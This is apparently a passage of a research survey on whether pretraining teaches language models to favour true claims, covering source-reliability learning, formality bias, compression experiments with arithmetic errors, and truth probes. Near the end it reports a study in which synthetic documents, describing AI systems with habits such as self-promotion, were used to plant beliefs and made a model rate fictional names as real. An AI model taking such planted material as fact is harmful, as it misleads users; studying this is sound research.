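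They first looked for such clusters in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled each event as certainly true, certainly false or something in between. Of the events labeled certainly true or certainly false, about 2.1% were false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

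The dataset follows a labeling scheme in which "certainly false" describes an event that the text presents as not having happened. An accurate report that police made no arrests would therefore contain a "certainly false" event. The figures show that denials cluster in news articles, but they are only weak evidence that errors do.

The rest of the paper asks what a model would learn if the hypothesis were true. Each training example has two statements, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both answers are random. A model that ignores the first statement should give the second correct answer a probability of about ρ. A model that checks the first statement can be almost certain after a true one and can spread its prediction over all the possible answers after a false one. When there are many possible answers,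 the loss it saves on the second answer is

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

This is 0.69 nats when half the examples are true and 0.056 nats when 99% are, so the incentive is small but not zero when falsehoods are rare.

Small models learned this in two phases. In the setting with 99% true examples, they memorized the facts within about 1,000 training steps. A linear classifier could separate true statements from false ones using the models' activations only after about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, the models became less confident in the correct answer after a false statement, which lowered their loss. The order makes sense, because a model can't distinguish a false statement from a true one until it has learned the right answer.

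When the simplest version of the network processes the statement that the capital of France is Rome, it adds four terms: minus France, plus the country whose capital is Rome, plus the answer it has stored for France, minus the answer in the statement. The result is Italy plus Paris, minus France and Rome. If the statement had named Paris, the terms would have canceled. A false statement therefore leaves the network with a list of numbers that is larger overall. The network then rescales the list to a standard overall size, a step called normalization, which shrinks everything else in the list, including the prediction for the next answer. The prediction shrinks less after a true statement, so it comes out sharper.

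Large models show some of the same behavior. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Meta's 2024 model Llama-3-8B sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations in the direction that separated true from false raised the probability of the correct answer, even with the false sentences still in the context.

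They also examined Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved at many stages of training. After 1,000 steps, the model could complete fewer than 1% of the test facts, and a probe couldn't detect whether the preceding statements were true. By the end of training, the model could complete 88% of the facts, and the probe scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two phases overlapped much more than in the small models, perhaps because training on web text keeps introducing new facts. Normalization didn't seem to produce the signal in Pythia, so large models probably use a different mechanism.

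In all of these experiments, "true" means "matches the usual answer in the training data". If most documents about astronauts repeat the misconception about why they float, a page with the correct explanation would clash with what the model has memorized, and the check would count against that page. Random errors are also easier to handle than real ones, which often follow from each other and from a shared theory.

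### Learning more from useful text

The results so far are mostly about how a model processes a page. During pretraining, each page also changes the model, and a page from a good source should change its later answers more than a page from a bad one. The training loss doesn't require this, but Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) found in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that it can happen.

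They gave 4,000 famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Some training documents defined an alias, and separate ones contained questions and answers about it, such as what xyz's occupation was (queen). Each definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. In the first stage of training, definitions with one tag (the good tag) always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other (the bad tag) never did.

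In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases with the same two tags, but with no questions, and all the definitions were correct. When asked about the new people, the model answered better if their definitions had carried the good tag. It had fitted both kinds of definition equally well, so it had learned the text of each, but it made more use of the ones with the good tag when answering questions in other documents. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model learned something about what to learn from, although nobody designed the training to teach it that.

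The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size, partly because the task requires facts about famous people that small models don't know. The effect also appeared in LLaMA2-7B, in other families of language models, and even in a network that reads images of digits.

This effect is only partly explained. A training step on one document moves the model's parameters in some direction, which may or may not also improve its answers to questions about the same person. After the first stage, training on definitions with the good tag moved the parameters in a direction closer to the one that improves those answers than training on definitions with the bad tag did. Why ordinary training has this result is still unclear. The effect weakened when each step averaged over more examples, as one theory predicts,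 but the model's performance on everything else also got worse.

Other results are harder to explain by reliability alone. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the good tag, and they couldn't explain why. The new tag lost this advantage when they combined the two stages into one. The effect also depended on word order. It disappeared when the alias came after the person's name, because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

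*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets these findings as a form of inference. The model has seen which source's statements fit the rest of the data, and the best explanation is that one source is reliable and the other isn't. This describes the outcome reasonably well, but it doesn't show that the network reasons this way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used only artificial data in their experiments, and they call testing on the training data of real language models an important next step. Sources on the web are much harder to tell apart than two fixed strings, unless developers add source tags.

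### Formal style as a cue

Existing models favor some kinds of writing, which suggests that pretraining has taught them something similar. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two biographies with conflicting birth dates, birthplaces, universities, majors and employers. They wrote the two biographies in different styles, with five versions of each, and fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on all of them. Then they put the conflicting facts into short, plain sentences and checked which one the model gave a higher probability.

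| Styles compared | How often the model favored the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |

With no preference, every figure would be close to 50%. The model favored newspapers and scientific reports over novels and social media, but not by a wide margin. Its preference for newspapers over novels stayed about the same (64.8%) when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so it wasn't just favoring text that looked like the test. Two Chinese models preferred newspapers to social media by similar amounts, and Pythia-6.9B did so 77.3% of the time. Among Pythia models, the preference grew with size.

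Li and colleagues think models favor a style when text in that style usually agrees with the rest of the data. To test this, they began biographies with the names of invented newspapers from two groups, and added plain biographies that supported one group more often than the other. The model favored the better-supported group, even on people with no supporting text, but showed no preference when both groups had equal support. It still favored the better-supported group when the groups differed only in whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

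The researchers also removed the model's preference for formal writing by having plain biographies support newspapers and novels equally often. When nine out of ten biographies supported the novels, the model favored novels. The model therefore uses formality as a stand-in for agreement with other text, and can stop using it if it no longer predicts that agreement.

The position of a clue also matters. The model developed similar representations for newspapers in the same group when the newspaper's name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end. A language model reads from left to right, so a name at the end can't help it predict the text before it. A model could therefore have trouble grouping web pages by source when the author's name or a satire notice appears only in the last line.

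These experiments fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, and the researchers didn't have the computing power to repeat them in pretraining. Other work tests how models react when a prompt names its sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models also prefer government and newspaper sources in that setting.

### A fringe site, a mistaken expert and a historical novel

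Grouping by source should work well for a careless forum post and a good encyclopedia, where style and accuracy go together. A more informative test would use sources whose style is a poor guide to their accuracy.

A well-written site arguing that NASA staged the Moon landings, with perfect spelling and a scientific tone, would start with the 0.82 from the first example. If the model identifies the central claim as false, the figure drops to 0.44. But such a site will probably also include accurate details about rockets and orbits, and three of these are enough to raise the figure to 0.89. A model that sorts sources into only two types would then predict that the site's next claim about the landings is true.

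A model can avoid this if it has learned a narrower category, such as technically literate conspiracy sites. Complaints about a cover-up would then count against a page, however well written it is. The web has plenty of text about the Moon landings, including many rebuttals, so learning this category would help the model predict that text. A new or obscure fringe theory may have only its own site and a few pages that link to it. Nothing in the training data then shows that its formal style is misleading. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings seem consistent with enough other text to pass as reliable. More pretraining doesn't steadily solve this either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch back and forth during pretraining between tracking what is true and what sounds true.

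The opposite problem occurs when a model correctly identifies a source as an expert, but the expert is wrong. Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for his work on chemical bonds and later promoted large doses of vitamin C to prevent colds. Trials have since found that regular vitamin C doesn't prevent colds in most people. In the arithmetic world, when an author had been truthful about three operators, the model predicted that the author's statements about the fourth would be true as well. The same generalization would lead a model to treat Pauling's claims about colds as true because he was right about chemistry.

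In one version of the experiment with tags, usually accurate tags outweighed direct evidence about individual people. The good tag was wrong for 5% of the people, and the bad tag was right for 5%. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model was more likely to repeat a wrong definition with the good tag than a correct one with the bad tag, even though the questions and answers about those people contradicted the wrong definitions.

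Many physicians in the same reliable group as Pauling disagreed with him, which helps a model judge his claims. But before the 1960s, few geologists challenged the view that the continents don't move. A model trained only on text from 1935 would have been right to treat geology textbooks as reliable, and would have learned this false view from them. Because Joshi and colleagues define truthful text by what most experts agree on, a model with a perfect truthful persona in their sense would make the same mistake. Grouping by source can make a model at most as accurate as the best group it can identify.

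A single level of reliability can't describe a careful historical novel. The dates, battles and street names in *War and Peace* are largely accurate, but Pierre's conversations are invented. Suppose a novelist is right about places 95% of the time and about what the main characters did 5% of the time. If the book makes equal numbers of both kinds of claim, its overall rate is 50%, which is far from the rate for either kind. The preference for formal text would make the model learn less from the novel's accurate passages than from the same facts in a newspaper. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis doesn't help, since a historical novelist deliberately puts true and invented statements side by side.

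The formula can account for this if the probability of a claim depends on its subject as well as its source. A model could learn that novelists are reliable about the layout of Moscow but not about who lived there, and there is enough writing about well-known novels for it to learn the difference. For a forgotten novel, it would have to rely on what it learned from other novels. That should be enough to identify dialogue and private thoughts as invented, but not a fictional minor general who appears in a list of real ones.

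Fiction also shows that text can be useful to a model without being true. Implicit meta-learning favors text that helps predict other documents. The Sherlock Holmes stories are extremely useful for this, because thousands of reviews, essays and quizzes repeat their details about Baker Street. A model should therefore learn the stories thoroughly, but it needs some other way to represent that Holmes never lived there.

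## Whether consistency gives true claims an advantage

Grouping text by source helps a model only if some group of sources is right. True claims might also have an advantage regardless of who wrote them. Training rewards a model for predicting text, and predicting text amounts to compressing it. True claims tend to follow from a few shared rules, while mistakes are often irregular, so true claims should take less space to store. If this argument works, a model could come to favor true answers without labels or knowing which sources to trust.

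In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested whether consistency favors true claims by training models on math problems with both right and wrong answers. He found that right answers had a modest advantage over random errors, but none over errors that all followed one false rule.

### Prediction as compression

A program can use a language model to store a text in less space. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the more probable the actual token was, the shorter the code the program writes for it. A method called arithmetic coding uses about −log₂ *p* bits for a token with probability *p*, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits for 0.9 and 6.6 bits for 0.01. To recover the text, another program runs the same model to get the same probabilities and uses them to decode the tokens.

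These code lengths are the same as pretraining's penalties, apart from the unit. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) points out that lowering a model's loss therefore also makes it a better compressor. In the mirror example, storing the 100 answers takes about 88 bits with the 0.7/0.3 prediction and 110 bits with the overconfident 0.9/0.1 prediction. In general, according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), the average code length is at most the entropy of the text (the minimum for any code), plus the gap between the model's distribution and the data's, plus 2 bits.

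This leaves out the size of the model, which the second program needs to decode the text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that, strictly speaking, the bits for the model's parameters should count too. Otherwise, a model could memorize any text and appear to compress it to almost nothing.

### Minimum description length

In 1978, Jorma Rissanen proposed the minimum description length principle, a way of counting both parts. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) states that the best explanation of some data "is provided by the shortest description of that data".

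Any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible, so finding a shorter description is a way of learning about the data. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but no other pattern, and that imbalance is enough to compress it to roughly 7,200 bits.

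In the simplest version of the principle, we choose the hypothesis *H* that minimizes

$$L(H) + L(D\mid H)$$

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the number needed to state the data *D* with its help. Take a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. Newton's law takes a few bits to state, and small corrections then cover the errors of measurement. A complicated curve through every point would need no corrections, but describing the curve would take more bits than it saved. This is a form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

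The length of a hypothesis's description, *L*(*H*), depends on the language in which we write it, which Grünwald calls a problem for the simple version of the method. He lists as an advantage that the method makes sense even if none of the hypotheses is true. But when the data are web pages, the shortest description describes what people wrote, and it may not also describe the world.

### Why truth might be cheaper to learn

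Suppose a text contains answers to 1,000 multiplication problems, and stating the rule for multiplication takes, say, 200 bits. If every answer is correct, we can reproduce them all from the rule. If each writer has instead picked at random from 16 wrong answers, we need another 4 bits per problem to record which one. But if the writers all follow the same false rule, such as multiplying the first number by one less than the second, so that 10 × 5 = 40, we need only a slightly longer rule.

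| Answers | Bits for rules | Bits for individual answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Random errors | 200 | 4,000 | 4,200 |
| One false rule | 210 | 0 | 210 |

The bit counts for the rules are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. With a million problems, encoding the random errors would take about four million bits, and the other two totals wouldn't change.

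Something similar could happen with web text. The same few facts about gravity help a model predict text about tides, satellites and falling objects, while one person's mistake about the date of a battle doesn't help it predict anything else. The misconception about why astronauts float is more like the false rule, because people who hold it give the same explanation whenever the subject comes up.

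The argument has a gap, because a model also has to predict the errors in its training text. If every problem appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, a perfect compressor would match those frequencies and favor neither, whether the errors are random or regular. A model can favor true answers only if it falls short of this ideal, perhaps because it has too little capacity or training to learn everything and so learns the rules that save the most bits.

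### Why pairwise comparisons flatter the model

Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and derivatives. In his main experiments, every problem appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The wrong answers were either random or followed one false rule for each kind of problem.

When a problem has many possible wrong answers, checking whether such a model gives the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one is a poor test of whether it prefers truth. Suppose half of the training answers are right and the rest are split equally among ten wrong answers. A model that simply matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05. It ranks the right answer higher in every comparison, although it has no preference for truth and gives wrong answers a combined probability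 of 0.5. Even if only 10% of the training answers were right, the right answer would have a probability of 0.10 and each wrong one 0.09, so the right answer would still rank higher every time.

To avoid this, Krestnikov compares the right answer *c* with all the wrong answers that the program generating the errors could have produced for problem *x*:

$$\text{share}(x) = \frac{P(c\mid x)}{P(c\mid x)+\sum_{f\in F(x)}P(f\mid x)}$$

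Here *F*(*x*) is the full set of those wrong answers. In the example, the probabilities of the ten wrong answers add up to 0.5, so the share is 50%, as expected for a model that only matches frequencies. The table compares this frequency-matching model with Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model, trained on random errors.

| Measure | Frequency matching with ten wrong answers | 86-million-parameter model |
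|---|---|---|
| Comparisons that the right answer wins | 100% | 87.4% |
| Share against one wrong answer | 91% | 77.6% |
| Share against all possible wrong answers | 50% | 59.0% |

The full share is only 9 points above the 50% that frequency matching would give. The other measures, including the pairwise comparisons, suggest a strong preference for truth, but they exaggerate it by a factor of three to four.

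### Random errors and false rules

The 59.0% result seems fairly solid, since it has a margin of 0.8 points and a second corpus gave 59.4%. But the formula leaves some doubt about what the result means. Suppose a model gives the right answer exactly half of its probability, but predicts only roughly which errors occur and puts some of the other half on wrong answers that aren't on the list. Those answers don't count in the total, so the right answer's share rises above 50%.

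The measure can also understate a preference for truth. Krestnikov claims a preference in the main corpus only at 86 million parameters. His figures for the smaller models imply shares of roughly 12%, 22% and 36%, rising with size. Small models are worse at calculating, so they probably spread their probability over many answers, including a lot of the wrong ones on the list. That would make a weak preference for truth hard to see, so the low shares don't show that small models prefer errors.

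The right answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any size, and its share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. The false answers were slightly shorter on average, which favored them. On problems where both answers had the same length, the right answer's share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

The models' own answers show the same pattern. After training on random errors, the 86-million-parameter models factored 70.4% of expressions correctly, compared with 38.3% after training on the false rule. For equations, the figures were 61.0% and 45.7%. Multi-step arithmetic was too hard for the models trained on random errors, which got none of it right.

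A further experiment varied whether the model could predict which error it would see. If writers choose between two false multiplication rules by coin toss, the model can't predict which wrong answer will appear. If they use one rule when the first number is even and the other when it is odd, the model can learn this pattern, which Krestnikov calls the selector. He kept the list of possible wrong answers the same and trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. With a learnable selector, the right answer's share fell from 55% to 43%.

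This is the best evidence that the structure of errors matters, because the same wrong answers did better once the model could predict them. It also extends the results to much bigger models. But the two corpora differed in other ways, and Krestnikov hasn't worked out why the share fell below 50% rather than stopping there. The models with more than a billion parameters were also trained on less than half of their corpus. Although the wrong answers together outweighed the right one, the right answer still tended to be more probable than the particular wrong answer that the selector picked.

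In one exception to this pattern, the models still favored the right answer even though the errors followed a single rule.

### When errors outnumber the truth

On many subjects a false claim is more common than the true one. To test this case, Krestnikov trained models of 3.5 million parameters on corpora that mixed correct answers with answers from a false rule in different proportions. Each problem appeared only once in this experiment. The rule gives just one wrong answer to each problem, so pairwise comparisons are fair.

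| Right / wrong answers in training | Comparisons that the false rule wins |
|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 52.8% |
| 40 / 60 | 72.2% |
| 30 / 70 | 85.3% |
| 20 / 80 | 90.4% |

At a 40/60 split between the true and false rules, the more common false rule wins 72% of comparisons, and being true gives a rule no advantage. The 72% doesn't mean that the model exaggerates the false rule's frequency. A model that matched the split perfectly would give every false answer a probability of 0.6, so the false rule would win every comparison.

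Random errors are different. In another experiment, models with 86 million parameters saw each problem once with the right answer and one, two or four times with different random errors.

| Errors for each right answer | Share expected from frequency | Actual share of the right answer | Share when answers have equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
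| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The right answer becomes less likely as errors become more common, but more slowly than its frequency would predict. With four errors for every right answer, frequency alone would give odds of 4 to 1 against it, but the model's odds were less than 2 to 1. These figures come from only two training runs at each ratio, on a slightly different set of test problems, which is why the first row is below 59%.

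According to the voting argument, scattered errors can make the right answer the most common one. Here, the model also gives that answer more probability than its frequency justifies.

### Claims that did not survive

An earlier version of *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* made stronger claims. It reported that the right answer beat one false rule in 47% of comparisons, two in 78% and ten in 88%. The model couldn't predict which false rule would come next, and Krestnikov took the increase as a sign that adding rules made the false system harder to compress.

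Frequency matching explains much of the increase. With one false rule, the right and wrong answers each have a probability of 0.5, so the comparison is close. With two, each wrong answer has a probability of 0.25, so the right answer wins easily without any preference for truth. When Krestnikov added up all the wrong answers, the right answer's share stayed flat or fell. An experiment on how long a description the errors needed had the same result. The paper's current version treats both as negative results and withdraws the claims that failed these checks. It also no longer treats the right answer's success in pairwise comparisons with random errors at 10/90 as evidence of a preference.

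Krestnikov also measured how much more gzip, an ordinary compression program, shrank the right answers than the wrong ones. Across nine conditions, this difference had a 0.67 correlation with how often the models preferred the right answer. The correlation falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance and relies on the same pairwise comparisons. He concludes that compression motivated the experiments but that they haven't shown it to be the cause of the models' preference.

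The remaining results are more credible because he has withdrawn others and published his code and records of more than 500 training runs. But this is a preprint by one author, and most of it concerns invented errors in mathematics, where right and wrong are unusually clear. In a small artificial world described in words, with 50 entities and 15 rules, the right answer won 58% of comparisons against random errors, though this too could come from frequency matching.

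Krestnikov's test on Wikipedia text was inconclusive. He replaced names in paragraphs with other names of the same type, which gave an average of 2,764 possible wrong versions of each test passage. A model trained on unaltered Wikipedia should have put nearly all of its probability on the right name. It put at most 5.6% there because the probabilities of the thousands of wrong names added up, so the measure couldn't detect a preference for truth. Pairwise comparisons were fair again when each name always had the same replacement, but the right version had the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of them.

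### Coherent stories and coherent theories

Philosophers also disagree about what truth is. According to the coherence theory, a claim is true if it fits with a suitable set of other claims, while the correspondence theory requires it to fit the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* credits Bertrand Russell with the best-known objection to the coherence theory, which he made in 1907. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" fits with one set of claims, such as a novelist's consistent account of her arrest, trial and execution, and "Jane Austen died in her bed" fits with another, so coherence gives no reason to choose the second.

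Choosing the larger or simpler set of claims isn't always possible, because two sets can be equally large and equally simple. This was roughly the case for Krestnikov's models when a true rule and a false one were equally common, and the models favored neither.

Defenders of the coherence theory answer that the set must consist of claims people believe, and nobody believes the set in which Austen hangs. This rules out novels but not conspiracy theories, which have sincere believers. One version of the theory uses the largest consistent set of claims that people currently believe. In 1935 that set would presumably have included the claim that continents don't move. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, doubt that any of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held the view that critics attack.

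The compression argument requires only a weaker claim, that coherence is good, though fallible, evidence of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes the philosopher C. I. Lewis's comparison with witnesses in court, whose matching testimony can decide a case even if no single witness could. This works only if the witnesses haven't agreed on a story beforehand. The standard reply, the isolation objection, is that beliefs could all fit together and still have no connection to the world. This objection partly applies to a model that learns only from text, although many of the writers had observed what they described.

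### Fitting with the rest of the text

A conspiracy theory can be consistent with itself and still conflict with much other writing. If no astronaut reached the Moon, something else has to explain the rocks that geologists in many countries have studied and the reflectors that observatories still aim lasers at. If Austen was hanged, we would expect court records and newspaper reports. A true claim usually fits all of this independent text without extra explanations, but a false one needs exceptions that make the description longer.

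The added length depends on the kind of exception. Explaining away every Moon rock, reflector and photograph separately would take a lot of space, while the claim that NASA faked the landings covers all of them and is very short.

Krestnikov tested this on a small scale in the earlier version of his paper. He added observations to the false multiplication rule, so that a prediction of 40 items, for example, was followed by a count of 50. This barely increased the models' preference for truth. The false prediction is always too low by the first number in the problem, so the model could learn the mismatch as one more rule. In separate tests, he then added a different excuse for each mismatch, such as that 5 is prime, and a single correction for all of them. In both cases the models still showed no preference for truth on problems without observations.

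Building a check into each problem worked better. The text would calculate a result and then, for example, undo the calculation to see whether it returned to the starting number. If the text wrongly gives 10 × 5 as 40, dividing 40 by 5 gives 8 instead of 10. In the smallest models, the right version won 71% of comparisons, against 44% when Krestnikov left out the check. This share ranged from 96% for undoing arithmetic to 35% for predicting a nearby point from a tangent line.

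These results are less encouraging than they look. The comparison included the text of the check, and without it the same models scored only 43% on single problems. The models had apparently learned that failed checks are hard to predict, without becoming less inclined to use the false rule elsewhere. Success also fell to 64% in models with 12 million parameters and 61% in models with 86 million. Krestnikov doesn't interpret the decline, partly because pairwise scores can shift with size for other reasons, but larger models may be better at predicting the failures. In the multiplication example, the gap between the starting number and the result of the check is always the first number divided by the second, so a model that is good at arithmetic could learn this pattern too.

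Real knowledge has far more connections than one check per problem, and Krestnikov leaves open whether enough of them would defeat a consistent falsehood. Nobody seems to have tested this on ordinary web text. One test would be to train two models on corpora that repeat the same false theory equally often, but remove from one corpus the independent documents that conflict with the theory without mentioning it. If the theory were that the Moon landings were faked, that would mean removing papers on lunar rocks but keeping articles that argue with conspiracy theorists. If the reply to the coherence objection is right, the model trained on the lunar rock papers should give the theory a lower probability, even though both models were trained on the same rebuttals.

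## How to tell whether a model takes a claim as true, false or fictional

Krestnikov judged his models by comparing the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers. That works for multiplication, because hardly anybody writes stories in which 10 × 5 is 40. On most subjects a probability is harder to interpret. After "Sherlock Holmes lived at", a model could give "221B Baker Street" the same probability whether it treats Holmes as a historical person or treats the sentence as being about the stories it has learned.

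Researchers test how a model treats a claim in four ways: they ask the model about the claim, read its activations with a probe, argue against the claim to see whether the model gives it up, or ask a different question whose answer depends on the claim. The table shows the results we would expect from a model that handles a fact, a fiction and a fringe theory correctly.

| Test | Surat is in India | Holmes lived in Baker Street | NASA staged the Moon landings |
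|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether it is true | Yes | Only in the stories | No |
| Read the activations with a truth probe | True | Depends on the probe's training examples | False |
| Argue that the model is wrong | It still says yes | It still says that this is true only in the stories | It still says no |
| Ask a question that depends on the claim | It uses the claim | It uses the claim only for questions about the stories | It doesn't use the claim |

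Real models often pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Is Harry Potter real?

The simplest test is to ask the model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, gave models prompts like "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They varied the wording of the prompt and used names that were real, such as penicillin and Princess Diana, names from well-known fiction, such as the Millennium Falcon, and names they had made up, such as Tavoxidine.

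The open model Qwen3-14B initially gave Harry Potter a 1% probability of being real and the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% probability. The researchers then trained it on synthetic documents, which are articles in which a language model presents something invented as real. These documents described AI systems with unusual habits, such as promoting themselves, and were unrelated to Harry Potter. Afterward, the model gave Harry Potter a 55% probability of being real and the Tyrell Corporation 53%.

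The change affected whole groups of names and also appeared in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the average probability for real names and the average for each other group.

| Model | Real minus fictional, before | After | Real minus made-up, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 84.8 | 38.6 | 87.4 | 31.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.5 | 50.3 | 78.0 | 22.6 |

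A probability of 55% doesn't show that the model treats a fictional name as real. The test allows only two answers, and a general shift towards answering "real" would raise the scores of fictional names but barely change the already high scores of real names.

A truth probe gives some evidence that the change went beyond the wording of the model's answers. In Qwen3-14B, the gap between real and made-up names on the probe shrank from 30.0 points to 9.7. Most of this came from real names, whose average score fell from 76% to 60%, while made-up names rose only from 45% to 50%. The model distinguished the two groups less clearly on both tests, but the group that moved most was different in each.

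One common precaution is to put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document. The model doesn't have to predict the tag, but it can learn to connect the documents' contents with it. In Qwen3-14B, the tag lowered the average probability for fictional names from 51.7% to 25.7%, and for made-up names from 58.8% to 27.7%. But it also weakened the behavior the documents were meant to teach, lowering the model's average score for that behavior by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale.

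### What a probe reads

Researchers turned to probes partly because a model's answer may not reflect everything in its activations. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that needs no labels. It takes pairs of opposite statements, such as "Surat is in India" and "Surat is not in India", and looks for a direction in the activations along which one statement in each pair scores high and the other low. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark instead used statements labeled true or false. They subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, and took the result as the direction of truth. A new statement counts as true if its activations lie far enough along that direction.

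Such a direction could exist because it helps a model predict what truthful authors will write. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, for example, probes worked better when the training data contained a truthful persona.

Early probes often got more questions right than the models did when asked directly. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) reproduced this result and attributed the advantage largely to the probes being better calibrated, rather than to models knowing more than they say. The advantage ranged from under 1 percentage point on one set of questions to over 20 on another. The probes had also learned from many labeled examples, while the models answered without any. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its direct answers were more accurate than the probe's by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two sets of questions and less accurate by 1.7 points on a third.

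It is also unclear what property a probe has found. Researchers usually trained and tested their probes on the same or similar collections of statements, and *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns that such probes may rely on accidental features of those collections. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), a probe might instead detect what people commonly believe. Most common beliefs about cities and chemistry are correct, so such a probe would do very well on simple facts but misjudge misconceptions and truths that sound false.

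Burns's method has the same problem. If most people believe a statement, most people reject its opposite, so scoring statements by popularity would also give opposite scores to the two statements in a pair.

### What is true and what sounds true

To separate truth from plausibility, researchers need claims that sound false but are true, or the reverse. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes a test that uses such claims in prompts, without a probe. The prompt first shows several obviously true or obviously false claims with their correct labels, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris (true) and that the Renaissance began in Japan (false). The model then has to label a surprising truth or a common misconception. One of these claims is that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, which sounds absurd but is true if a day is measured from one sunrise to the next.

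The rules "label what is true" and "label what sounds true" both fit the examples perfectly. A model that learned the first rule should label the test claims correctly, while one that learned the second should get most of them wrong.

The researchers ran the test on copies of two open models, Olmo 3 and Apertus, that the developers had saved during pretraining. Accuracy fluctuated as the models shifted back and forth between the two rules, even late in training, while their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Such changes can be sudden. In an arithmetic test from the same study, the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 went from 81% correct to 0% and back to 81.7% while training on about 40 billion tokens, less than 1% of its training data.

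One more training step barely changed the models' answers, so noise from individual steps doesn't fully explain these shifts. Averaging several neighboring copies reduced the shifts but did not remove them. The researchers suggest that simple ways of solving a problem compete with general ones for the model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data may determine which the model uses.

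A model that gives the wrong label may still know the facts about Mercury. The examples in the prompt fit both truth and plausibility, so a model could represent both but label claims by plausibility. The results show that a single copy of a model is weak evidence about what pretraining produces in general. Training a probe on obvious claims leaves the same ambiguity, so the probe also needs testing on surprising truths.

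### Familiar and unfamiliar claims

A test could also measure familiarity instead of truth. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of statement about places, medicines and the meanings of words. Their examples about places include the following.

| Kind | Statement |
|---|---|
| True | Surat is in India |
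| False | Palembang is in the Dominican Republic |
| Fictional | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean |
| Invented | Norminsk is in Jamoates |

Bikini Bottom comes from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, so a model has probably read about it. The researchers generated the names Norminsk and Jamoates for the study. They estimated familiarity from the probability models gave the last part of each statement. On average, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false, fictional and invented ones. A model that used this kind of familiarity to measure truth would therefore tend to rate false claims about real places above correct claims about cartoons.

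The main experiment tested whether such statements could change a model's answers about real facts. The researchers put 100 statements of one kind in front of a question about a different, true statement, and the model had to choose between "true", "false" and "neither". They counted how many true statements the model labelled "true" without the extra text but not with it. The table gives the median over 21 open models. It has two figures for invented statements because the researchers made two sets, one imitating the letter patterns of the true and false statements and the other imitating those of the fictional statements.

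| Subject of the question | After fictional statements | After invented statements |
|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | 27% | 51% and 53% |
| Meanings of words | 34% | 49% and 67% |

Fictional statements that are correct within their stories caused even less damage, at 17% for cities and 29% for words. The pattern was weaker for medicines.

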